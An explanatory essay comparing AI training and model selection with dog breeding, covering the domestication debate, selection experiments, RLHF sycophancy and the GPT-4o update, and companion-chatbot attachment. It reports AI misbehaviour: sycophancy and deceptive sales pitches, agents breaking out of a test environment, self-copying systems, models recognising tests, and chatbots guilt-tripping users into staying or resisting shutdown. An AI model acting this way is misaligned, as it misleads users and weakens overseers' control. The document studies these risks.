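A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, contains billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*, which determine what text it produces. Developers start with random weights and give the model a passage with the next word hidden. Their software measures how wrong the model's guess was, then works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. It moves every weight a little in the better direction and goes on to the next passage. This procedure is *gradient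 descent*, and for a single weight it comes down to

*new weight = old weight − step size × slope*

where the slope is how steeply the error rises as the weight increases. With a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.001, the weight drops by 0.002. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model predicts text well. Developers then use a similar procedure with a different score, often one that reflects people's ratings of the model's answers, so that highly rated answers become more likely.

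Developers also compare versions of a model, release the ones they prefer and drop the rest, and customers decide which released models to keep using. These choices resemble a breeder's choice among pups. Gradient descent has no equivalent in dog breeding, because breeders can only choose among the dogs that happen to be born.

### The argument from domestication

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would make advanced AI selfish. He relied on three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the differences. Competing AI systems could meet all three. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), reply that domestic animals meet them too, and that many of those animals are docile. Their argument has three premises:

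1. Selection tends to produce selfish, domineering creatures when it is blind, meaning that nobody with foresight is doing the choosing.
2. People control which AI systems companies develop and release.
3. Such control can produce docility. Many dogs are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding.

Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition between AI companies is not, by itself, a reason to expect selfish AI. If customers and regulators want safe systems, competition may even make them safer, as it did with airliners. This conclusion is narrower than claiming that AI will be friendly. They set aside other arguments that AI could become dangerous, including the argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to protect itself and gather resources.

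Dogs are an awkward example for the third premise. Boudry and Friederich define domestication by human control of reproduction, which excludes most dogs. Dogs may have become friendly less because of breeders than because calm animals got more scraps and people killed those that bit. Belyaev's foxes are better evidence, because he did control their breeding. But he also tested every fox for tameness, which most dog owners never did with their dogs.

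Uncontrolled breeding may also produce friendly dogs, but village dogs depend on people for food, and people can kill the dangerous ones. An AI system that could get its own computing power and avoid being switched off would be in a very different position, so the dogs' friendliness may not be a reason for optimism about such a system.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two limits to their argument. First, whether domesticated animals or AI systems are safe depends on what the breeder wants. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Second, the argument doesn't apply to systems that have "gone feral", meaning that they copy themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do. Blind selection could then favour the systems best at spreading and avoiding removal.

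Researchers have debated in the journal PNAS how close AI is to evolving outside human control. *Evolvable AI* (2026), by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments and control erodes. Boudry agrees with the distinction but thinks AI is still firmly in the first category. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they ran on. They accept that this copying did not result from evolution, but argue that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible.

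Boudry's description of today's systems as under "total domestication" is hard to defend. A reader commenting on his *What Does AI Want?* pointed to agents running on OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Like a dog that has jumped a fence, these agents hadn't founded a feral population, but people didn't have total control of them. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that the distinction between breeding and ecology will help regulators little until someone can measure when a system has moved from one to the other.

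### Spaniel genes and silent calculators

Boudry and Friederich call it "gratuitous" to describe the genes of cocker spaniels as cleverly manipulating breeders. The genes produce irresistibly cute dogs, and people respond by breeding them, which makes more copies of the genes. But people breed dogs with floppy ears because they like floppy ears, so we don't need to imagine that the genes have a plan. Boudry and Friederich think talk of selfish genes helps mainly when no person is doing the selecting. They also think it is gratuitous to describe simple AI systems as cunning manipulators of their developers.

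They are right that the genes need no plan, but the breeder still may not get what he wants. Suppose he wants spaniels that find game birds, but he picks pups at eight weeks, before he can see them hunt, and always takes the one with the sweetest face. After ten generations, his dogs have very sweet faces but may hunt no better than before. Their looks steered his choices, even though neither the dogs nor their genes were trying to influence him. The selection model in the previous section works the same way.

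Boudry partly accepts this. Müller and colleagues had asked who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more of its active ingredient. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that if AI manipulates people only in this sense, the worry is a familiar one about addiction, and the harm comes from human intentions, as it does when a tobacco company designs an addictive cigarette. That explanation fits the tobacco company but not the spaniel breeder, who had no bad intentions and still didn't get what he wanted. Boudry also writes that companies, regulators and consumers have pushed AI to be so helpful and cooperative that it is "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". So even on Boudry's account, domestication has produced traits that its selectors find annoying.

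He also argues that having many breeders is safer. Many owners with different tastes produced the different kinds of dog, and similarly varied users should make it less likely that all AI systems develop in one bad direction. This is reasonable where tastes differ. But if almost everyone likes a baby-like face, or likes to hear that they are right, adding more breeders won't cancel out that preference.

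The PNAS debate led Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, to test whether selection could produce bad behaviour in AI agents that had no aims of their own in the matter. They put 20 agents in a simulated market and gave them sums with five-digit numbers. The agents all ran on the same language model and differed only in their standing instructions. Each agent earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong. In one version of the market, the researchers fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, they did not fine wrong answers but charged agents one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with one whose instructions were a reworded copy of a profitable agent's.

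| Condition | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Tokens used, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 to 383 |

These are averages over ten runs. No agent knew the payment rules, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could have been deliberately exploiting the rules. Accuracy collapsed in the second market because selection for short answers removed the written working. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and got more sums right (a correlation of 0.82 across 1,751 agents). By the end, one set of surviving instructions began "You are a silent calculator".

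This is a clear example of a correlated response, and it shows that a system can get worse at its job without scheming. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic knowing that working and accuracy were linked. The second market also paid for wrong answers, which most customers would stop doing once they noticed. The first market supports Boudry, since fining errors directly produced accurate agents. People can get the trait they want by selecting for it, but only if they can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

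### Judging by outward behaviour

Müller and colleagues argue that breeding AI can go wrong even while people stay in control. As systems become more complex, nobody will understand how they work inside, so people will have to judge them by testing their behaviour. Such tests are poor at finding rare catastrophic failures.

Boudry concedes that this is probably true and "not without risk", but adds that until recently all breeders worked this way, choosing dogs by looks and behaviour without knowing anything about genes. He and Friederich had already compared opaque AI systems to traditional breeding, and noted that such breeding sometimes went badly, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous.

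The precedent is only mildly comforting, because mistakes with AI can be much larger. If a breeder misjudges a dog that bites once in ten years, the mistake affects one household. Suppose an AI model does something disastrous in one conversation out of 100,000. A developer who runs 10,000 randomly chosen test conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If people then have a billion conversations with the model, the disaster will happen about 10,000 times. Developers have some advantages over breeders, though. They can search for failures deliberately instead of testing at random, and they can withdraw or retrain a faulty model much faster than anyone could change a breed of dog.

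A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. Boudry and Friederich object that a system would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness, so the argument risks being circular. That is a good reply to the claim that natural selection alone would make AI selfish, but it doesn't help if selfishness could come from somewhere else, a question they set aside.

Boudry has since argued that language models only appear to deceive. He says a moth with false markings on its wings deceives in the biological sense because the markings help its genes spread, whereas a deployed model's future doesn't depend on how well it deceives. This doesn't fit well with his earlier essay, which says that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively and select against the behaviour in later releases. If companies remove the deception they detect, deceptive tendencies that escape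 detection are more likely to survive. This requires no intention from the model, just as the markings require none from the moth. It is uncertain whether such tendencies would build up over many generations of models, as a fully Darwinian explanation would require.

Müller and colleagues also object that people bred animals for superficial traits, such as fur colour or milk, whereas they will select AI for intelligence, which is what lets people control other species. This is wrong about dogs, which were selected for tameness, a trait that has a lot to do with control. Boudry answers that chess programs have played far better than any human for years without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is weak evidence about systems that write software and use computers. Dogs are also weak evidence about whether people could control a more intelligent AI,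 since nobody has bred a dog more intelligent than a human.

### Christiano's comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a much darker conclusion from natural selection in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Evolution selected people for having offspring, but people still invented contraception. They expect AI training to go wrong in a similar way, producing systems that do well in training but pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

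Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that natural selection is a relatively weak analogy for AI training, mainly because people can deliberately shape how they train an AI. He said that animal breeding would be a better one. He imagined a programme that bred humans to be friendly and *corrigible*, meaning willing to accept correction, and thought they would quite likely be both, at least across the range of behaviour that humans show now. He added that the programme might keep working until their descendants were far more capable than anyone alive today, if the smartest of the friendly humans ran it carefully at every stage.

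Christiano offered this as a tentative conclusion, and he wrote in the same post that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately taking power from humanity. The first part of his prediction fits the foxes. Animal breeding doesn't test the second part, in which each generation has to judge a more capable one. His prediction also assumes careful breeders, but much of the selection on dogs was careless or unplanned.

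Yudkowsky praised Christiano's post as a whole, but neither he nor Soares seems to have replied to the point about breeding. A staff member at their institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has given a personal answer that compares AI training to the evolution of tigers. Deer can't easily tell orange from green, so a tiger's bright orange coat hides it well enough from them, even though it stands out to human eyes. Selection acted only on what the deer could see. Developers may likewise shape the behaviour they check while other traits develop unnoticed. Dog breeders have had this problem too, since the flat faces they wanted in pugs came with breathing trouble. The staff member expects worse surprises from AI, because breeders at least start with an animal whose basic nature they know.

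This is a good reason to doubt that friendly behaviour in tests guarantees friendliness everywhere, but a weaker reason to think that almost anything could be going on inside a model. Gradient descent tends to find fairly simple solutions, and separately trained networks often represent information in similar ways. Training may therefore produce quite regular results, but that is reassuring only if developers pick training examples that distinguish the trait they want from others that look like it.

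### Superintelligent dogs

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, compares breeders, who choose the conditions their animals live in, with developers, who choose the texts and tasks they train a model on. The essay therefore argues that we should judge dogs by how they behave in human homes rather than by how well they maximise their number of offspring. It finds dogs somewhat reassuring by that standard, because few attack people unprovoked and those that do mostly come from breeds selected for aggression. It also cites dogs' strong hormonal response to human faces, but the studies of gaze and oxytocin are too inconsistent to provide strong evidence.

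The essay's next thought experiment is a dog that keeps its psychology but becomes superintelligent. The dog would still love being with people who feed it, play with it and look after it. But it might be able to create owners who would love it more deeply and care for it better than humans do. A civilisation of such dogs could fill the world with happy dogs and ideal owners. To get there, it might ignore people, change them by force, or kill them off by using up the resources they need, even if the dogs weren't aggressive and didn't dislike anyone.

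Real dogs get attached to particular people, so a superintelligent dog might protect its own family, but that attachment might not protect anyone else. The thought experiment is useful because we can't tell from a dog's behavior in an ordinary home whether it cares about its owner's welfare or about the things she provides. Both kinds of dog greet her at the door, and they would behave differently only if a better owner were available.

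The essay is more hopeful than this story suggests. It points out that people breeding dogs for intelligence would have a long time to breed them for better goals too, and that developers could likewise pause to check a model as its abilities grow. They could also build artificial situations in which helping a person requires a different action from pleasing her, and train the model to help. But they would have to think of those situations in advance and reward the help even when the person liked it less.

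### Where training differs from breeding

The differences between training and breeding don't all favour one side.

| Difference | Which way it cuts |
|---|---|
| Breeders wait for useful variation, while gradient descent calculates an improvement to every weight | Towards whatever the score rewards, good or bad |
| Developers can put a model through far more situations, including rare ones, than a breeder can stage for a dog | In favour of friendly AI |
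| A model can represent what people value, while a dog's genes contain no such concept | In favour, if the model acts on what it represents |
| Developers can examine a model's weights, though they understand them poorly, while traditional breeders knew nothing about genes | Slightly in favour |
| Breeders start with a social animal they know well, while a model's nature is less familiar | Against |
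| A model may recognise a test and what the testers want | Against |
| Developers select models for growing intelligence, while dogs have stayed less capable than people | Against |
| Many copies of one model can share the same fault | Against, though one fix can reach all of them |

The LessWrong essay emphasizes the third difference most. A language model can explain what people want from a companion animal better than most dog owners could, and developers can train it to use that knowledge, for example by gently challenging a distressed user's irrational belief. But the essay says a model may instead go along with the user's delusion because developers have also trained it to be enjoyable to talk to. Knowing what would help doesn't prevent this if the training rewards something else.

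The first difference affects how quickly things can go wrong. Harris (2026) contrasts the random mutations of DNA with the strongly directed design of future AI systems by earlier ones in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. According to a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could also pass on traits it had acquired. The release quotes Steels, who calls its potential speed "deeply alarming". Speed is an advantage if developers reward the right thing, since they could remove a bad habit in days, while a breeder would need generations.

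In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) work out what happens when a scoring system rewards the wrong thing. In their model, each individual takes one of two actions, and only one of the actions succeeds in each generation. If the first succeeds 70% of the time, a population grows fastest in the long run when 70% of its members choose it. Agents speed up their own evolution by generating variants of themselves and keeping those that score best. If the scoring system wrongly treats 50% as ideal, the agents' scores improve as they approach 50%, but by Lo and Zhao's formula, a population that settles there grows about 8% less per generation than it could. Trying more variants only gets the population to 50% sooner. Natural selection acts on real results instead of scores, so it can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly.

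## What user approval selects for in AI

Developers often use scores that depend on *user approval* to help decide which AI behaviours and models to keep. User approval here means users' ratings, preferences, continued use and purchases. Helpful answers usually earn approval, but people may also approve of an answer because it flatters them or agrees with them when it shouldn't. AI researchers call such flattery and unwarranted agreement *sycophancy*.

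### Three routes

Approval affects AI systems through training, product tests and customers' choices.

In training, people compare two answers to the same question, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. In a product test, a company gives a new version to a small group of users and checks whether they like or use it more than the old one. People also choose between products, and a company that loses too many customers has to change its chatbot or shut it down.

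Product tests and customers' choices give people more time to judge than training does. During training, someone comparing two answers may spend a minute on each, long before anyone finds out whether the advice was good. A customer can cancel a subscription a year later because the advice kept turning out badly. But customers may never discover many errors, such as a wrong date in a history essay.

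### How a slight preference becomes a habit

To train a model on people's comparisons, developers usually assume that each answer has a score, *r*, and that people's choices depend on the difference between the scores:

*P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(rA − rB))*

*P(B over A)* is the chance that a person prefers answer B to answer A. It is 50% if the two answers have equal scores and 73% if B's score is one point higher. Developers fit a second model, called a reward model, so that its scores match people's choices as closely as possible. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

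Suppose someone asks whether their business plan is sound. Answer A explains that the business will run out of money by spring, and its quality is worth 1.0. Answer B mentions the problem only vaguely, so its quality is worth 0.6. But it also calls the plan brilliant, and this flattery is worth another 0.5. B's total is 1.1, and people prefer it to A about 52% of the time.

That is barely more than half, but training can amplify it. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. If *β* is the strength of that limit, ideal training multiplies the odds of giving B, the flattering answer, instead of A by exp((rB − rA)/β). A model that initially gave each answer half the time would end up giving B 73% of the time if *β* were 0.1, and more than 99% of the time if it were 0.02, even though users only slightly preferred B.

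If flattery were worth only 0.3, people would prefer A, the franker answer, about 52% of the time, and training would favour it. An answer as good as A that also praised the plan would score 1.5 and beat both. Training on preferences therefore reduces usefulness mainly when people don't want to hear the useful answer. As in the selection model for dogs, the outcome depends on how much weight people give to each trait and whether the traits conflict.

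### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how training and product testing went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

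Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.90 to 0.82. If that share drops to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.84 to 0.80, even though its scores on the two signals, and those of the frank answer, are the same as before.

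OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the update's other evaluations generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released it. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

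This is good evidence that users can approve of a version that its developer soon regards as a mistake. It is less clear how much the thumbs signal contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI monitored over that weekend, so it may have helped correct the problem as well as cause it.

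### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of training models purely to win people over. Two small language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about the news. A third model played 20 audience members, who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou trained each writing model on the winning messages, and in a second version they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

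The trained models generally won more often with simulated audiences. Real people comparing sales pitches also chose the trained Llama's over the original's in 520 of 925 cases (56%). But most of the harmful behaviours that El and Zou checked for also became more common. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

The paper's abstract makes some of these effects sound larger than they were. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The 14% rise was from 2.28% of Llama's pitches to 2.60%. If Llama wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, the number of misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance.

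After training, disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts, or from about 17 posts to 49. In Llama's posts it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, even though the audience liked the new posts better. So training a model to please an audience can make it less truthful, but it doesn't always do so.

### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Personal advice is a harder case, because people often want comfort as well as information. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as actively affirming a user's views. The researchers gave GPT-4o different instructions to create a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and one that challenged users.

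In one experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three chatbots, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

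In another experiment, the team randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. On a seven-point scale, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. The difference is small, since a random user of the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied than a random user of the neutral one about 56% of the time. The groups didn't differ reliably in how much time they spent with other people.

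The researchers deliberately chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. They also removed affirming language from the neutral chatbot's answers, so it may have been less friendly than most commercial products. Users of the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on its advice, which was more self-focused than the other chatbots' advice. The experiments show that people can prefer a chatbot without thinking that its advice is better. They don't show that following the advice left people worse off, because the researchers didn't measure whether anyone's problem improved.

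### Side effects of what customers pay for

Customers can also make a system less useful even when it doesn't flatter them. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% as a side effect of charges for tokens. Similarly, if users rated quick answers more highly, a chatbot could gradually stop checking its facts.

The market also lost most of its variety. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder. In the market that fined wrong answers, an average of five founding lines survived. Losing variety could make a mistake harder to undo, because by the time customers started to care about accuracy, there might be few accurate agents left to copy. Real developers can avoid this problem by keeping old versions of a model, as OpenAI did.

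### When approval follows real help

Responses that users approve of are often useful too. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is why the company wanted to use the signal. Someone whose code doesn't run has little reason to praise the chatbot that wrote it. Pilgrim's agents also became far more accurate when the market fined wrong answers. Approval should work best where people can quickly check the result, as they can with a spreadsheet formula but not with advice about a marriage.

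Many users also notice flattery and dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Some users gave the chatbot deliberately bad business ideas to see whether it would object. Others compared its answers with those of rival chatbots, or pretended to be someone else when asking about their own work. Users who find praise irritating would score answer B lower for its flattery.

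Noshin and colleagues searched for posts with words related to sycophancy, so their sample over-represents people who had noticed it. They also found users who wanted affirmation, often because they were isolated or dealing with trauma, and they argue that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. Comfort can help people, as it helped the widower who slept better after getting a dog. But a chatbot can comfort someone without agreeing with them, and the difference may matter a great deal in a crisis.

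Developers have also acted against sycophancy when users liked it. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would block a release over bad behaviour even if user tests looked good. It later replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among the improvements. Many users complained that the new model was cold.

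It is harder to say how much sycophancy has fallen across the industry. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation that found sycophantic behaviour in about 58% of the interactions it tested, but developers have since replaced many of the models of that period. We also can't simply compare that figure with a newer one from another test, because researchers measure sycophancy in at least five ways, as *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found. Some check whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user asks if it is sure, while others check whether it adapts its opinions to a user's description of themselves. A model could improve on the first test and get worse on the second. To show progress, researchers would have to give old and new models the same questions.

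### What care elicitation would mean for an AI system

For an AI system, *care elicitation* means getting people to keep using and supporting it, rather than to feed and shelter it as they would a dog. People might pay for the system, spend time with it or campaign against its removal. They also do these things for systems that are simply useful, so their support is a sign of care elicitation only if they would not give it when judging the system by its results alone.

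Knox and colleagues describe several cases where the results seem to matter very little. In one experiment, more people left a small robot on when it fearfully objected to being switched off than when it didn't object. Many of them said they had felt compassion for it. Some users of Replika, a companion app, feel guilty about deleting their account or leaving it idle. Another study found that when users said goodbye to popular companion chatbots, the chatbots often tried to make them feel guilty or hinted at what they would miss.

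These replies are probably the closest thing in AI to a cat's food-seeking purr. They don't help a user who wants to go to bed, but they may keep the user talking. If developers reward longer conversations in training, or keep the model version that leads to longer conversations, such replies will become more common.

Knox and colleagues also worry about what they call the *empathic shutdown problem*, in which people who are attached to an AI system refuse to turn it off even though they believe it is dangerous. They did not test this possibility. The robot experiment makes it plausible, but that robot was harmless, and people might act quite differently if they thought it could hurt someone.

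### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model as an option. It removed the model again on 13 February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were protesting again, partly because the newer model seemed colder.

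Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business. These percentages are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general, because the posts came from only 381 accounts.

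Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. About 40% gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to the changes, and some gave two:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and an ongoing relationship | 37% |
| Conversational style and quality of answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
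| Wider social values | 25% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11% |

The campaign was only partly a case of care elicitation. Some people had lost a tool that worked well for them, and others objected to a company taking away something they had paid for. But the most common reason was users' ongoing relationship with GPT-4o, and many of those users would probably have defended it even if a newer model had given them better advice.

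*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who regards users' attachment to a model as a safety concern in itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. This could happen, but many people also protest when a company discontinues a product they like, such as a shampoo. It would be more worrying if users kept defending a model after learning that it had harmed them.

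The protests kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day when it retired the model. That figure may understate how many people liked the model, because it was no longer the default and users had to select it. It could also still be a lot of people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in spring 2025, and 0.1% of that is half a million. Posting under the hashtag peaked around the final retirement, but this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision.

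The campaign may have had more influence on later models. OpenAI says that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personalities, and that users can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. These models therefore kept some of GPT-4o's appeal, though not necessarily its sycophancy. As Knox and colleagues note, a chatbot can stay friendly while correcting a user's mistakes. But Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which training models to be warmer could make them less accurate and more sycophantic, so developers can't assume that they will get warmth without sycophancy.

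### A companion company goes bankrupt

People can become attached to an AI and still come to harm. On Character.AI, which had millions of active users, people talk to invented characters, and some have become intensely attached to them. Knox and colleagues describe a teenager in Florida who became increasingly isolated as his relationship with one character deepened, and who killed himself shortly after it asked him to "come home".

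Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. Users who are attached to a chatbot cost its company money when they talk to it for hours and pay little or nothing. Their attachment can also lead to lawsuits if they come to harm.

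But the characters didn't disappear when the company's money did. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that a buyer bid more than $32 million for the platform, including its brand, apps and AI models, and that it will keep running. Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for another $20 million. The platform is a bit like a dog that gets a new home because its owner can no longer afford to keep it. The buyer was presumably paying partly for users' loyalty, but the price doesn't show how much that loyalty was worth.

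A single bankruptcy can't show whether attachment helps products survive on average. Testing that would require comparing companion apps with similar costs and prices but different levels of user attachment. The case does show that making people love a chatbot isn't enough by itself to keep a company solvent.

### Supporting the systems that help

Attachment would do less harm if people gave their support mainly to systems that had helped them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, calculate how accurate people would need to be. In their model, an AI system can use some of its resources to help people, or use all of them to copy itself. Occasionally, a failure hits all the copies of a system at once, and people restore some of them.

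Let *s* be the chance that people restore a copy that helped them, and 1 − *s* the chance that they restore one that didn't. If people offer no other reward and the systems can't restore themselves, selection favours some helping only when

*s > ((1 − p)c + p) / ((1 − p)c + 2p)*

Here *p* is the chance of a failure in each generation of AI systems, and *c* is the share of its resources that a system gives up by helping. If *p* is 2% and *c* is 5%, *s* has to be above about 78%. If people restore whichever systems they like, whether or not those systems helped them, *s* is 50% and selection favours no helping. Even if people never made a mistake, selection would favour systems that helped only 40% of the time, because failures are rare and helping always uses some of a system's resources.

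The result is much better if people also reward helpful systems when nothing has gone wrong. If these rewards make up for what a system loses by helping, and go to helpful systems more often than not, selection favours systems that always help. Paying customers already provide such rewards, so the 78% threshold is too pessimistic for today's market. But the experiments on personal advice suggest that people sometimes choose a chatbot for reasons other than its helpfulness, so the rewards may not always go to the systems that help.

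### Where the comparison with dogs holds and fails

The comparison with dogs holds best for how people choose. Users respond to both how good and how pleasant a chatbot's answers are, much as owners respond to both a dog's work and its charm, so choosing by the overall experience may produce more of either. People can also judge too early in both cases. A company that tests an update for only a few days hasn't seen how the chatbot's advice turned out, just as the spaniel breeder hadn't seen his pups hunt when he chose them.

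The comparison with dogs works less well when we consider who receives the care. A dog that gets extra food eats it and may leave more pups as a result. When someone renews an AI subscription, the money goes to a company, whose managers decide what the next model will be like. They can deliberately copy a popular trait or remove it despite protests. The outcome therefore depends much more on the company's goals than the evolution of village dogs depended on anyone's plans.

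A chatbot's flattery can also do a kind of harm that a dog's face can't, because people ask chatbots for advice on matters such as whether to stop taking a medicine. A chatbot can tell each user what that person wants to hear, whereas a dog has the same face for everyone. Two people divorcing each other could both ask the same model who is being unreasonable, and both could come away feeling that they were right.

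### Telling a useful system from a liked one

Usefulness and appeal both raise ratings and return visits, so these measures can't separate the two. A less useful AI can even get more return visits, because someone whose problem is solved may not come back for months, while someone who gets only sympathy may return every night. The following measurements would do better.

| Measurement | Useful system | Merely liked system |
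|---|---|---|
| Results weeks later, with users assigned to versions at random | Better than with the alternative | No better, despite higher ratings |
| Ratings of the same advice with the compliments removed | Change little | Fall sharply |
| Judgements when each side describes the same quarrel | Stay the same if the facts do | Favour whoever is asking |
| Ratings after users learn how the advice turned out | Hold up or rise | Fall |

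Results measured weeks later, such as whether the code still works, whether a student passed the exam without help, or whether someone is sleeping better, are the most informative because they don't depend on how much anyone likes the system. Removing the compliments would show how much flattery adds to a rating, which is the 0.5 in the business plan example. The quarrel test is easy enough to run on every new model, but it covers only one kind of sycophancy.

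Batzner and colleagues found that none of the sycophancy measures they reviewed included people's own perceptions of the model's behaviour. An automated test might count "I can see why you're upset" as sycophantic even when the person hearing it takes it as ordinary politeness.

The most informative measurement would be to follow the people in product tests for longer and ask what happened after they took the AI's advice. Companies already run these tests to compare versions, so they have much of what they need. This would be slow, and users might reasonably not want to tell a company how their marriage or their illness turned out.
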